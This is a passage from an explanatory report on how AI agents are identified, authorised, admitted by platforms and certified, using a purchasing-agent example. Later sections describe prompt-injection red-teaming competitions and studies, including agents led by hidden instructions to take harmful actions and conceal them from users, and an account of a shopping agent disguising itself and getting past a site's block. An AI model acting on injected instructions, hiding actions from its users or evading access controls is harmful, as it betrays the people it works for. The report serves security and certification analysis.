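Two extensions help with these problems. DPoP ties a token to a private key, so a thief would need both. Rich Authorization Requests can state permissions precisely, for example a payment of £4,800 to the valve supplier, where older tokens might have allowed any payment. With either extension, the supplier must still recognise the authorisation server that issued the token, and it may not if the two companies have never dealt with each other.

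Consumers' agents are the hardest case for NIST. Many people simply give an agent their own password, so a business can't tell whether it is dealing with the customer or the agent. NIST argues that people will keep sharing passwords unless the safe method is also the easy one.

### Verifiable credentials

A verifiable credential is a signed digital statement about someone or something. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, publishes the data format. For example, an industry association could sign a statement that a manufacturer is a member. The manufacturer would store the statement and show it to suppliers, who could check the association's signature without contacting the association each time.

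Almost anyone can issue a credential about almost anything. A company registry could confirm that the manufacturer exists, the manufacturer could state that its agent may spend £5,000, and a testing company could report that the agent kept to that limit in several hundred mock purchases. The format is therefore well suited to a certifier's findings, but the label "verifiable" is slightly misleading. The supplier verifies only who made the statement and that nobody has altered it, so a credential from a careless testing company would also pass.

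South and colleagues see privacy as the main advantage of credentials over OAuth-style logins. The holder can limit what it reveals to the facts a transaction requires, and no central identity provider has to learn about every transaction. But login systems already have widely tested methods for renewing and withdrawing tokens, which a system based only on credentials would have to rebuild. South and colleagues expect a mixture to be more practical, such as an ordinary agent token with a credential inside it.

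The routes differ most in who signs and in what the supplier learns about the agent:

| Route | Who signs | Identity | Operator | Authority | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | Registration authority and certificate authorities | Domain and declared version | Company code, if included | No | No, but the card can link to audits |
| Web Bot Auth | Operator or agent provider | Domain | Only as far as the domain reveals it | No | No |
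| SPIFFE | The operator's own identity server | Program within a company | Only if the supplier knows whose server it is | No | No |
| OAuth | Authorisation server | Registered app or account | Account holder, if the service checked | Yes, within the token's limits | No |
| Verifiable credential | Any issuer | Whatever the issuer states | Whatever the issuer states | Yes, if the issuer can grant it | Only the issuer's findings |

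An operator can combine several of these schemes. The purchasing agent could sign its request with a key from the manufacturer's domain, present a token that allows it to spend £5,000 and attach a testing company's credential. The supplier would then have to make sure that all three referred to the same agent. Otherwise a dishonest operator could attach a credential copied from a better agent, the copying problem Chan and colleagues described in 2024.

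### Why delegation through several agents is hard

Suppose the purchasing manager authorises the purchasing agent to spend £5,000 on valves. The agent asks another company's sourcing agent to find a seller, and the sourcing agent places the order with the valve supplier. The supplier needs to know whether the authority for the purchase comes from the manager, whom it has never dealt with. According to *AI Identity*, no standard ready for everyday use lets every service along such a chain verify this.

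The purchasing agent could pass its token to the sourcing agent. The sourcing agent would then have all the powers that token grants, and the supplier couldn't tell which agent had placed the order. If either agent leaked the token, the manufacturer would have trouble finding out which one had done it.

A better method is token exchange, an OAuth standard from 2020. The sourcing agent gives the first token to an authorisation server and receives a new one, which names the sourcing agent as the current actor and the manager as the person it acts for. The new token can also list earlier actors, such as the purchasing agent. The standard requires services to ignore those earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, but the list can help an investigator afterwards. The supplier also has to trust the server that made the exchange, and three companies that have just met may not have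 a server they all trust.

Signing every grant in the chain could reduce the need for a common server. The manager signs a grant to the purchasing agent, which signs a narrower grant to the sourcing agent, and the supplier checks both signatures. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a format for representing such chains in existing login systems. The supplier would still need a reliable way to confirm that the first key belonged to the manager and that the manager was authorized to spend the manufacturer's money.

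Agents can together exceed the original spending limit even when every grant is validly signed. Suppose the purchasing agent hires two sourcing agents and grants each £5,000, so that whichever finds the valves first can buy them. Each grant is within the manager's limit, and each supplier sees a valid chain. If both agents buy, the manufacturer spends £10,000. Grants of £2,500 each would prevent this, but would also rule out a single order for £3,000. To let either agent spend up to £5,000 without the total exceeding that amount, someone has to keep a running total and approve each purchase against it. A bank can do this for payments from one account, but two unrelated suppliers have no shared record to check.

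The task can also change as it moves along the chain. The manager may have asked for valves that can withstand hot water, and the purchasing agent may have passed this on as "standard valves, quick delivery". The signatures and the spending limit would still be valid. Transaction tokens, one of the extensions that NIST mentions, would carry information about the original request along the chain and help ensure that authority shrinks at each step. But they are intended for programs within one trusted domain, so on their own they wouldn't get the manager's instructions safely to an unknown supplier. Even if the original instructions did arrive, the supplier's agent would still have to understand them.

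### Which of these are standards

Many of these proposals have names that make them sound more settled than they are. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. If a working group adopts the draft, its file name normally starts with "draft-ietf". *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) cites both a working group's draft, draft-ietf-oauth-identity-chaining, and an individual's draft, draft-wahl-scim-agent-schema, which has its author's name in place of "ietf". After further review, the IETF may publish a draft as a numbered document called an RFC, although not every RFC is a standard.

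OAuth 2.0, token exchange, DPoP, Rich Authorization Requests and HTTP Message Signatures have all completed the IETF's standards process. W3C has approved its format for verifiable credentials, and SPIFFE is an established open-source specification developed outside the IETF. Most of these are general tools that predate the current interest in agents.

The parts designed specifically for agents are much less settled. ANS version 2 was an independent submission intended as informational, so publication in that form would not have made it an IETF standard. It was due to expire on 15 October 2026. The AIC proposal for a special type of agent certificate is also a draft. OIDC-A is one author's proposal, although Nagabhushanaradhya calls it a "standard extension".

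NIST is trying to establish how far existing standards can be applied to AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to build and document working examples with commercially available products, and listed MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE among the candidate technologies. It also asked for advice on basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last beyond one task, and how to limit an agent's access when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses.

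NIST drew on those responses for its August post, which recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out design principles for the systems that manage these identities.

The project starts with agents inside companies and government agencies, where one organisation can control both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues leave out external agents from untrusted sources for now, though they say later work could cover public-facing agents. The valve supplier therefore can't yet expect the project's guidance to cover a purchasing agent from a company it doesn't know.

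## Who already decides which agents get in, and who is shut out?

Companies are already deciding which outside agents to deal with, without waiting for NIST's guidance. Visa and Mastercard approve the agents that pay through their programmes, the web security company Cloudflare keeps a list of agents it considers legitimate, and Amazon has blocked agents that its customers sent to its shop. Some of their reasons concern fraud and security, and others are commercial.

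### How Visa and Mastercard admit agents

Visa (2025) developed the Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare and released it in October 2025. The protocol helps online shops distinguish approved shopping agents from other automated visitors, such as programs that test stolen card numbers.

A developer who wants an agent to use the system first joins Visa's agent programme. According to Visa's developer documentation, the developer must become a "solution-approved participant", complete related certification programmes and meet compliance and security requirements. The developer must also enrol in the Trusted Agent Protocol and two other services. One replaces card numbers with payment tokens, substitute numbers that Visa can restrict or cancel. The other lets cardholders approve payments with a passkey, a private key stored on a phone or computer.

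The agent then signs its requests to shops, using the same underlying standard as Web Bot Auth. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that the shop, or the company that delivers its web pages, checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. The signed message also shows whether the agent is there to look at a product or buy it, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*. The message can help the shop recognise a returning customer.

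Mastercard announced a similar programme, Agent Pay, in April 2025. It registers and verifies agents before they can pay, and issues "agentic tokens" that tie a card to a particular agent and to the cardholder's consent. The cardholder's bank can then see that an agent made the purchase.

Both networks can remove an agent without asking each shop to act. If Visa deletes an agent's key from its registry, shops that check the registry stop recognising the agent. Visa can also cancel the agent's payment tokens. The agent could still visit shops as an unapproved program, or type an ordinary card number into a checkout page.

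Older card rules mostly determine who bears fraud losses. When a thief uses a stolen card online, the shop usually bears the loss, unless the cardholder's bank authenticated the purchase. As with bank payments, a wrong purchase by an approved agent isn't clearly unauthorised, so the customer may have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

### Keeping proof of what the customer approved

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with support from more than 60 organisations. It focuses on proving what the customer agreed to. In the first version, a customer who is present for the purchase signs the exact basket and price. A customer who won't be present signs conditions in advance, such as "400 valves for at most £5,000", and the agent can buy when an offer meets them. If the customer later denies the order, the shop can produce the signed record, which AP2 calls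 a mandate.

AP2 needs an admission system like Visa's alongside it, because a mandate doesn't determine which agents a shop should admit. AP2's first version suggested that participants start with manually compiled lists of the parties they trust.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, began work on AI agents in 2026. Its starting points for a common format include AP2 and a comparable Mastercard format. With a common format, shops would not have to handle a different record for each card network, but each network would still decide which agents to admit.

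### How Cloudflare sorts agents from unwanted bots

About a fifth of websites use Cloudflare, which sits between a site and its visitors. Cloudflare estimates how likely each visitor is to be a program, and the site's owner can let suspected programs through, give them a test or block them.

Cloudflare has long kept a list of "verified bots", such as search engine crawlers. In August 2025 it added a category for "signed agents", which act for individual users and identify themselves with Web Bot Auth signatures. Operators apply to Cloudflare to be listed, and site owners can set one rule for the whole category.

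That month Cloudflare also removed the AI search company Perplexity from its verified bots, acting on its own accusation that Perplexity had disguised its crawler as an ordinary browser to get around blocks. Perplexity denied this and said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's.

Critics object that such lists make Cloudflare a gatekeeper for the web, though site owners choose their own rules and any site can check Web Bot Auth signatures without Cloudflare. But small shop owners are unlikely to study a list of agents, so Cloudflare's default settings matter a great deal. If every site using Cloudflare refused unlisted agents, an unlisted agent comparing prices at five randomly chosen sites would have a 67% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.8^5). Cloudflare also sells services to agent developers, so it isn't a neutral judge of those customers' competitors.

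### What Perplexity's shopping agent did on Amazon

Perplexity's dispute with Amazon began in November 2024, over a feature that bought goods for customers through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, Kaba (2025) says that Perplexity agreed to stop using agents in Amazon's shop until the companies reached terms.

In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that when a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. On the facts before the court, only the browser on the user's own computer communicated with Amazon.

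Amazon noticed the assistant in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. By Amazon's account, Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the assistant, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got past the block. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

### The arguments over Comet

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* quotes Amazon's complaint. Amazon argues that agents must identify themselves because their use of password-protected accounts creates risks for its customers, but Perplexity's Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. Amazon also fears that criminals could hijack the assistant and steal customers' data. It complains, too, that Comet spoils the shopping experience. For example, according to Kaba's letter, Comet doesn't let customers add a product to a delivery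 they are already expecting.

Perplexity called Amazon's threat "bullying" (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). On appeal, it argued that the ban was meant to stifle AI rivals. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026) supported Perplexity on behalf of digital-rights groups and the browser maker Mozilla. The American Civil Liberties Union also objected to Amazon's argument, describing the assistant as a digital tool that acts with the user's consent (ACLU, *Sigificant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle*).

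A post on Educated Guesswork, whose author used to work at Mozilla, partly defends the disguise. The browsers Vivaldi and Brave also often identify themselves as Chrome, because some sites work badly with browsers they don't recognise. The post argues that Amazon has a conflict of interest over the shopping experience, since it earns money from sponsored products that an agent can ignore. If a site's terms could dictate which software its visitors use, the site could also ban ad blockers.

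The security argument is stronger. Educated Guesswork accepts that instructions hidden in a product photo could make an agent buy things or post fake reviews, and that no complete defence exists. Amazon can't investigate or limit an agent that it can't distinguish from a person. But once Comet identifies itself, Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, can also block it for commercial reasons. Perplexity therefore had little to gain from identifying Comet without some assurance that Amazon would admit it.

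### How the courts have ruled

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. According to Courthouse News, she found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* explains that she relied on an earlier case involving Facebook, in which users' consent was not enough once the site had expressly withdrawn permission. Her order barred Perplexity's agents from password-protected parts of Amazon and, Search Engine Journal reports, required the company to destroy data it had collected there through Comet.

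The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal. At the hearing in June, Amazon's lawyer argued that Perplexity must be the one acting, because the assistant stops working without a connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could run a smaller model on the user's computer, and that Amazon would probably be just as unhappy.

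On 4 August the court cancelled the injunction. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges held that "whoever" means a person. They considered the assistant a tool and the user the one accessing Amazon, since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place.

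The ruling is narrow. The judges said they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Many agents contact websites from their provider's servers, and a court could treat those providers differently. The ruling also leaves Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service.

Contract law can be a serious threat. Ropes & Gray cite the case of hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn. In 2022 hiQ won an appeal under the anti-hacking law, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ was placed under a permanent injunction and had to pay $500,000 in damages.

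On 21 September 2026 Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon relies on contract law in the complaint and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

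None of these rulings gives customers a right to send an agent to a site against the site owner's wishes. They do make it harder to use the anti-hacking law against the developer of an agent that works through the customer's own browser. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users instead. He sees a trade-off, because site owners need to keep out hostile visitors, but people can't check every site's terms before each visit.

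### Who pays for closed and open admission

Certification could make exclusion less arbitrary, but its cost weighs most on small operators. If an agent needs a £50,000 approval every year, an operator with 10 million users pays half a penny per user, while one with 1,000 users pays £50. If four gatekeepers each require their own approval at that price, the small operator pays £200 per user. Established companies might therefore welcome strict requirements that their smaller rivals can't afford.

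Separate approvals can also divide the network into closed groups. Visa's protocol and Web Bot Auth use compatible signatures, so an operator can use much of the same software for both, but Visa's approval doesn't require Amazon to admit the agent. If large platforms admit only agents from companies they have deals with, the manufacturer's purchasing agent may never see the cheapest valves.

Open admission leaves more of the cost with the relying party. Suppose a shop makes £5 on a £100 order, after £95 in goods and other costs. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent and the shop can't recover the goods, it loses £95, which is its profit on 19 honest orders. Open admission therefore also favours large companies. Amazon can pay a team to detect bad agents, but a small shop has to buy protection from a company such as Cloudflare or refuse agents altogether.

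### The limits in Europe's Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act is the main legal model for stopping platforms from using security as an excuse to exclude rivals. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose services typically have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

Article 6(4) requires a gatekeeper to let people install other companies' apps and app stores on its operating system. Article 6(7) requires it to give other companies free access to the same system features that its own products use. The gatekeeper can still take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system, but it has to justify them. Apple, for example, still notarizes iPhone apps from rival stores.

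If a similar rule covered shopping agents, Amazon would have to name a specific security risk, such as hidden instructions in product photos; lost advertising income wouldn't count. It would also have to explain why a milder measure, such as asking the customer to confirm each purchase, wouldn't be enough.

Enforcement is slow and contested. In September 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings over how Apple should make iPhone features available to other companies' devices, such as headphones and watches. The Commission issued detailed instructions six months later, and Apple challenged them in court. Apple has also delayed some new features in the EU and blamed the Act, so access rules can also make users wait longer for features.

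The Act wouldn't give Comet a right to access Amazon's marketplace, even in Europe. The Commission has designated the marketplace as a gatekeeper service, but Articles 6(4) and 6(7) concern operating systems and virtual assistants. A separate duty of fair access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. The Act's list of services doesn't include card networks. Agents on phones have better prospects, since in January 2026 the Commission began specifying what access Google must give rival AI services on Android.

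### Would a right to send an agent work?

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a delegation right that would apply to shops and other platforms with user accounts. Account holders could authorise an agent to do what they may already do by hand, but no more, and could withdraw permission at any time. They would remain the platform's customers. The right wouldn't allow the agent to bypass security or collect data freely.

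Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements. Under platform control, the platform can refuse any agent, while under user control, the customer can send any agent. Under certified delegation, the platform must accept an agent that meets verifiable requirements, including security, limits on traffic and records for auditors, but can refuse one that doesn't.

In their economic model, the user, the developer and the platform each invest in agents before they agree on terms. The three then divide the gains by a rule called the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which they could join.

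Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordering agent would create £100,000 of value on a platform, but its developer must first spend £40,000 adapting it. If the platform can refuse the agent, there is no gain unless all three take part, so each gets an equal share of £33,333. The developer would lose money, so it doesn't build the agent.

Now suppose the user has a right to send the agent, and the agent would be worth £60,000 even without the platform's cooperation. The platform adds £40,000 if it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, and nothing otherwise. Its share falls to £13,333, while the user and the developer get £43,333 each. The developer now makes a profit of £3,333, so it builds the agent. The weakness of user control is that the developer would also build the agent if it caused £20,000 of fraud losses for other people.

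Certified delegation is meant to keep the incentive to build while excluding unsafe agents. But in this example, the developer would not build the agent if certification cost it more than £3,333. Certified delegation does best in Zhang and Xu's own simulations of the three arrangements, though they describe the results as illustrations, not estimates for any real dispute.

Under the proposal, Perplexity would have had to stop evading Amazon's security measures and make Comet's actions open to audit. In return, Amazon couldn't have refused Comet merely because it was automated. This would give developers a reason to identify their agents, which they largely lack today. A regulator would still have to decide whether Amazon could refuse an agent, or charge it a fee, because it skips advertisements.

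The case for a delegation right is weaker for messaging apps, because an agent that summarises someone's conversations also reads messages from people who never agreed to it. Zhang and Xu cite a dispute between the Chinese messaging app WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao, and accept that messaging platforms may need more control.

Open banking in Europe already works much like certified delegation, and many banks offered poor interfaces at first. A shop required to admit certified agents could likewise make their access slow or unreliable, so a right of access would also need rules on the quality of that access.

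A delegation right also depends on having an account. If the manufacturer has never bought from the valve supplier, its purchasing agent has no account privileges to use, and the supplier could still turn it away.

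## What would certification test, and how much would a pass prove?

Certified delegation only works if someone can check that an agent meets the requirements. A certifier could check at least five things about the manufacturer's purchasing agent, listed from easiest to hardest. Among the existing schemes, ISO/IEC 42001 and STAR for AI assess organisations. AIUC-1 is a commercial standard for AI agents, and Agent Reliability Profiles are a proposal for finance.

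| What is tested | Input | Pass criterion | Existing scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol conformance | Requests to a running agent | Replies match the specification | A2A's test kit |
| Operator's security practices | Policies, settings and records | An auditor finds the required controls | ISO/IEC 42001, STAR for AI, part of AIUC-1 |
| Delegated authority | Tasks within, near and beyond the agent's limits | No forbidden action | Agent Reliability Profiles |
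| Resistance to hostile instructions | Messages with instructions hidden in them | The agent doesn't obey them | Technical tests in AIUC-1 |
| Conduct among many agents | A simulated market or network | No agreed criterion | Agent Reliability Profiles, in part |

### Checking the protocol

The A2A Project's official test kit, the *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)*, runs against a live server, according to the documentation of *a2a elixir*, a software library for the protocol. The kit separates mandatory tests from optional ones and uses the Agent Card to decide which apply, so an agent whose card claims fewer features faces fewer tests.

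Many agents might fail even this. *a2a-compliance*, a separate testing tool for operators, cites a report by the protocol's maintainers that real-world compliance was "near zero", although many sites advertise A2A support. The tool grades agents from non-compliant to full-featured and adds some security checks that the official kit lacks. Tests like these take few resources to run, so a certifier can repeat them after every update. But like the conformance tests for trading algorithms, they provide little information about an agent's decisions.

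Some certificates don't require much more. Accenture's *Functionality Certification* checks whether an agent works with A2A, MCP or the consulting firm's own AI Refinery platform. The only documentation it currently checks for is a README file. The safety test sends harmless and malicious prompts through the platform. An agent passes if more than 80% of the harmless prompts get through and the platform's guardrails block more than 80% of the malicious ones.

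A certified agent could therefore let through almost one malicious prompt in five. If each prompt had an independent 20% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten would have an 89% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.8^10). Accenture runs more tests than it publishes, but the published threshold would be far too low for an agent that can spend money.

### Auditing the operator

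ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for it and how the organisation handles risks. Outside auditors certify companies against it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the closest thing to a certification regime for AI, but points out that it does not certify how any particular agent behaves. The manufacturer could hold the certificate even if its purchasing agent ordered the same valves twice.

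STAR for AI, run by an industry association called the Cloud Security Alliance, has a similar limit. A company can publish its answers to a standard questionnaire about its AI controls, or go further and have an outside auditor assess it. The supplier would learn whether the manufacturer has a procedure for changing its agent's instructions, but not whether the current instructions are good.

AIUC-1 combines an audit with tests of the agent. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC, the company behind the standard, first helps the client fix any gaps, then tests the running agent for problems such as data leaks, unsafe tool calls and obedience to hidden instructions. A final audit determines whether the agent meets the standard. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* explains that BSI, the British standards body, audits the client's policies and operational controls. AIUC both helps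 clients prepare and runs the technical tests, so some of the doubts about the independence of auditors paid by certificate authorities also apply to it.

According to *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, a page for a testing tool, AIUC-1's numbered requirements include resistance to attacks (B001) and restrictions on unsafe tool calls (D003), and the standard requires outside adversarial tests every quarter. Quarterly testing is frequent for an audit, but an agent's model or instructions can change many times in three months. The standard is also updated quarterly, so a supplier comparing two certificates would need to know which edition each one used. arc42's *AIUC-1* describes the standard as a commercial initiative driven by one small company.

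### Testing whether an agent stays within its authority

Hsu and colleagues propose a more precise kind of certificate, the Agent Reliability Profile. Hsu used to head the US regulator of national banks and now works with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Their September 2026 paper is a working draft for financial firms, though they think other industries could adapt the approach.

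A Profile covers one deployment, meaning a particular model with particular instructions, tools, credentials and controls. Its scope is

S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is how independently the agent works, O is the setting it works in, A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited types of action, and C is the set of controls around it. For the purchasing agent, these might be:

- **T:** it handles a whole purchase but asks a person when unsure.
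- **O:** it buys standard industrial parts from British suppliers.
- **A⁺ and A⁻:** it may request quotes and place orders, but may not change bank details or hire other agents.
- **C:** separate software enforces a £5,000 limit, and a log records every action.

The scope determines the tests. A tester could give the agent an ordinary order, a quote for £5,001, an offer of a discount in return for a year-long contract, and a task during which the price database stops responding. The agent should complete the ordinary order and stop or ask for help with the others. The tester repeats the scenarios because an agent based on a language model can respond differently to the same task.

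The tester also sets minimum requirements, called floors, before the tests begin. An agent that fails any floor does not get the Profile, however good its average result. For example, if a floor forbids changing a supplier's bank details, an agent that did so once would fail even if it completed 99% of its orders correctly.

If the operator claims that a manager approves every important action, Hsu and colleagues want evidence of how long approvals take and how often the manager edits or rejects an order. A manager who approves everything at a glance provides little control, so the Profile would treat the agent as more independent than its settings suggest. The tester can also insert wrong orders to see whether the manager notices, then block them before they do any harm.

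A Profile can have one of three levels of assurance. At Level 1 the operator compiles its own documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent to test it. At Level 2 the operator tests the agent, and at Level 3 a qualified independent assessor does. Each part of the scope gets its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of them. If three parts are independently tested and one is supported only by documents, the headline level is Level 1. This stops an operator from advertising the level of its best-tested part as if it applied to the whole scope.

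Each Profile lists changes that would void it or require a partial retest, such as new tools, broader credentials or a model update that could alter the tested behaviour. The valve supplier would still need proof that the agent contacting it was the deployment described in the Profile. Hsu and colleagues leave that to identity schemes, most of which can't yet prove what software is running.

### How many clean trials are enough?

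Suppose a certifier runs the purchasing agent through n mock purchases and sees no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 test purchases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At 100,000 connections a day, that allows up to 100 failures a day. The certifier would need 300,000 purchases without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

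Published tests of agents are usually much smaller. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the attack success rate. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) found no successful attacks in 140 multi-step trials on two other models, a bound of 2.1%. The researchers originally counted two successes in 158 trials but excluded both because the bank balance the agent had to report had changed during the experiment.

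The software company UiPath mentioned more than 2,000 risk scenarios when it announced its AIUC-1 certification, according to *AIUC-1* (2026), a wiki page about the standard. If the agent had passed 2,000 independent scenarios without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.15%.

These bounds assume that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Repeats of a scenario aren't independent trials if the aim is to predict behaviour in other scenarios. If the 3,000 mock purchases were 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the agent always passed or always failed a given scenario, they would count as only 30 trials and the bound would be about 10%.

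Results from one setting also may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A certificate based on the coding test would have greatly understated the risk for an agent that clicks through suppliers' websites.

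### Attackers don't send random samples

The statistics apply least well to hostile instructions, because the attacker chooses the messages. Once a dishonest supplier finds a message that works, it can send that message to every purchasing agent it deals with.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by Gray Swan, an AI security company. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%, so the model apparently resisted some attacks much more reliably than others. The single-attempt figure is of little use for judging the risk from an attacker with plenty of time, and a certifier can't calculate the other figures from it.

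Gray Swan has also run large public competitions to attack agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. In one scenario, they tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. Automated judges assessed the attempts, and experts from the UK and US governments' AI institutes handled appeals.

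About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded, but every model failed at least once in every type of test. Counted by user session, instructions hidden in outside material, such as a document, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly to the agent. A purchasing agent is exposed to the more effective kind of attack because it reads outside material all day.

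Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attempt made the agents break their rules in 20% to 60% of the situations. With ten attempts, most models broke their rules in nearly every situation.

### The 2026 competition and its successors

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second competition, which used only hidden instructions. For an attack to succeed, the agent usually had to carry out a harmful action without revealing it in its final message to the user. For example, an email assistant might mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

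Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of working attacks.

The participants could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages a dishonest supplier would usually lack. But they could send only one message, whereas a supplier can negotiate for days. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as a measure of security in real use. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, argues that security tests have to keep changing because attackers do. A fixed set of certification questions would therefore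 soon be out of date.

Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has since announced a three-week contest against agents as companies deploy them. The best models have become much better at resisting attacks. The Decoder reports that in a Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for its predecessor.

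The average across models is much worse. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded across a range of newer and older models when an AI judge scored the results, and 15.4% when a set of fixed rules did. A certifier would therefore have to publish its scoring method along with the result.

### What a stronger attacker found

The clearest evidence that a clean result depends on the attacker comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used AI models to attack other models in 100 scenarios. To succeed, the attacker had to make an agent take a specific action unrelated to its task, such as recording someone's health data while booking a tutor. The researchers turned off Google's extra defences outside the model.

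Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks from three weaker Gemini models in all 100 scenarios. A certifier who treated these as independent trials would have calculated an upper bound of 3% on the rate of successful attacks. When Gemini 4 Argon itself was the attacker, it succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios with up to 150 attempts per scenario, and in 34 with up to 320. The scenarios and the defending model were the same, so changing the attacker was enough to make the 3% bound wrong.

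A certificate for resistance to hostile instructions therefore needs to state who attacked the agent, how many attempts they had and what they knew about it. The certificate may also become less reliable even if the agent doesn't change, because next year's attackers will have better models. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should not rely only on making the model more resistant.

### Why a certifier can't test every pair

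An agent that behaves well with one supplier may behave differently with another. A group of n agents can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 agents can form 499,500. At 3,000 mock purchases per pair, testing them all would take about 1.5 billion purchases. Each new agent would add at least 1,000 pairs. If every agent changed once a week, the certifier would have to repeat all the tests each time. Testing groups of three, such as a buyer, a supplier and a carrier, would take far more purchases, because 1,000 agents can form about 166 million such groups.

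A certifier could test a random sample of pairs instead. If 3,000 random pairs had no failures, the upper bound would again be 0.1%, so up to 500 of the 499,500 pairs could still be bad. Dishonest operators would look for those pairs. Or the certifier could test every agent against the same 20 counterparts, some honest and some hostile. That takes only 20,000 pairings and makes results comparable, but operators might tune their agents to those 20.

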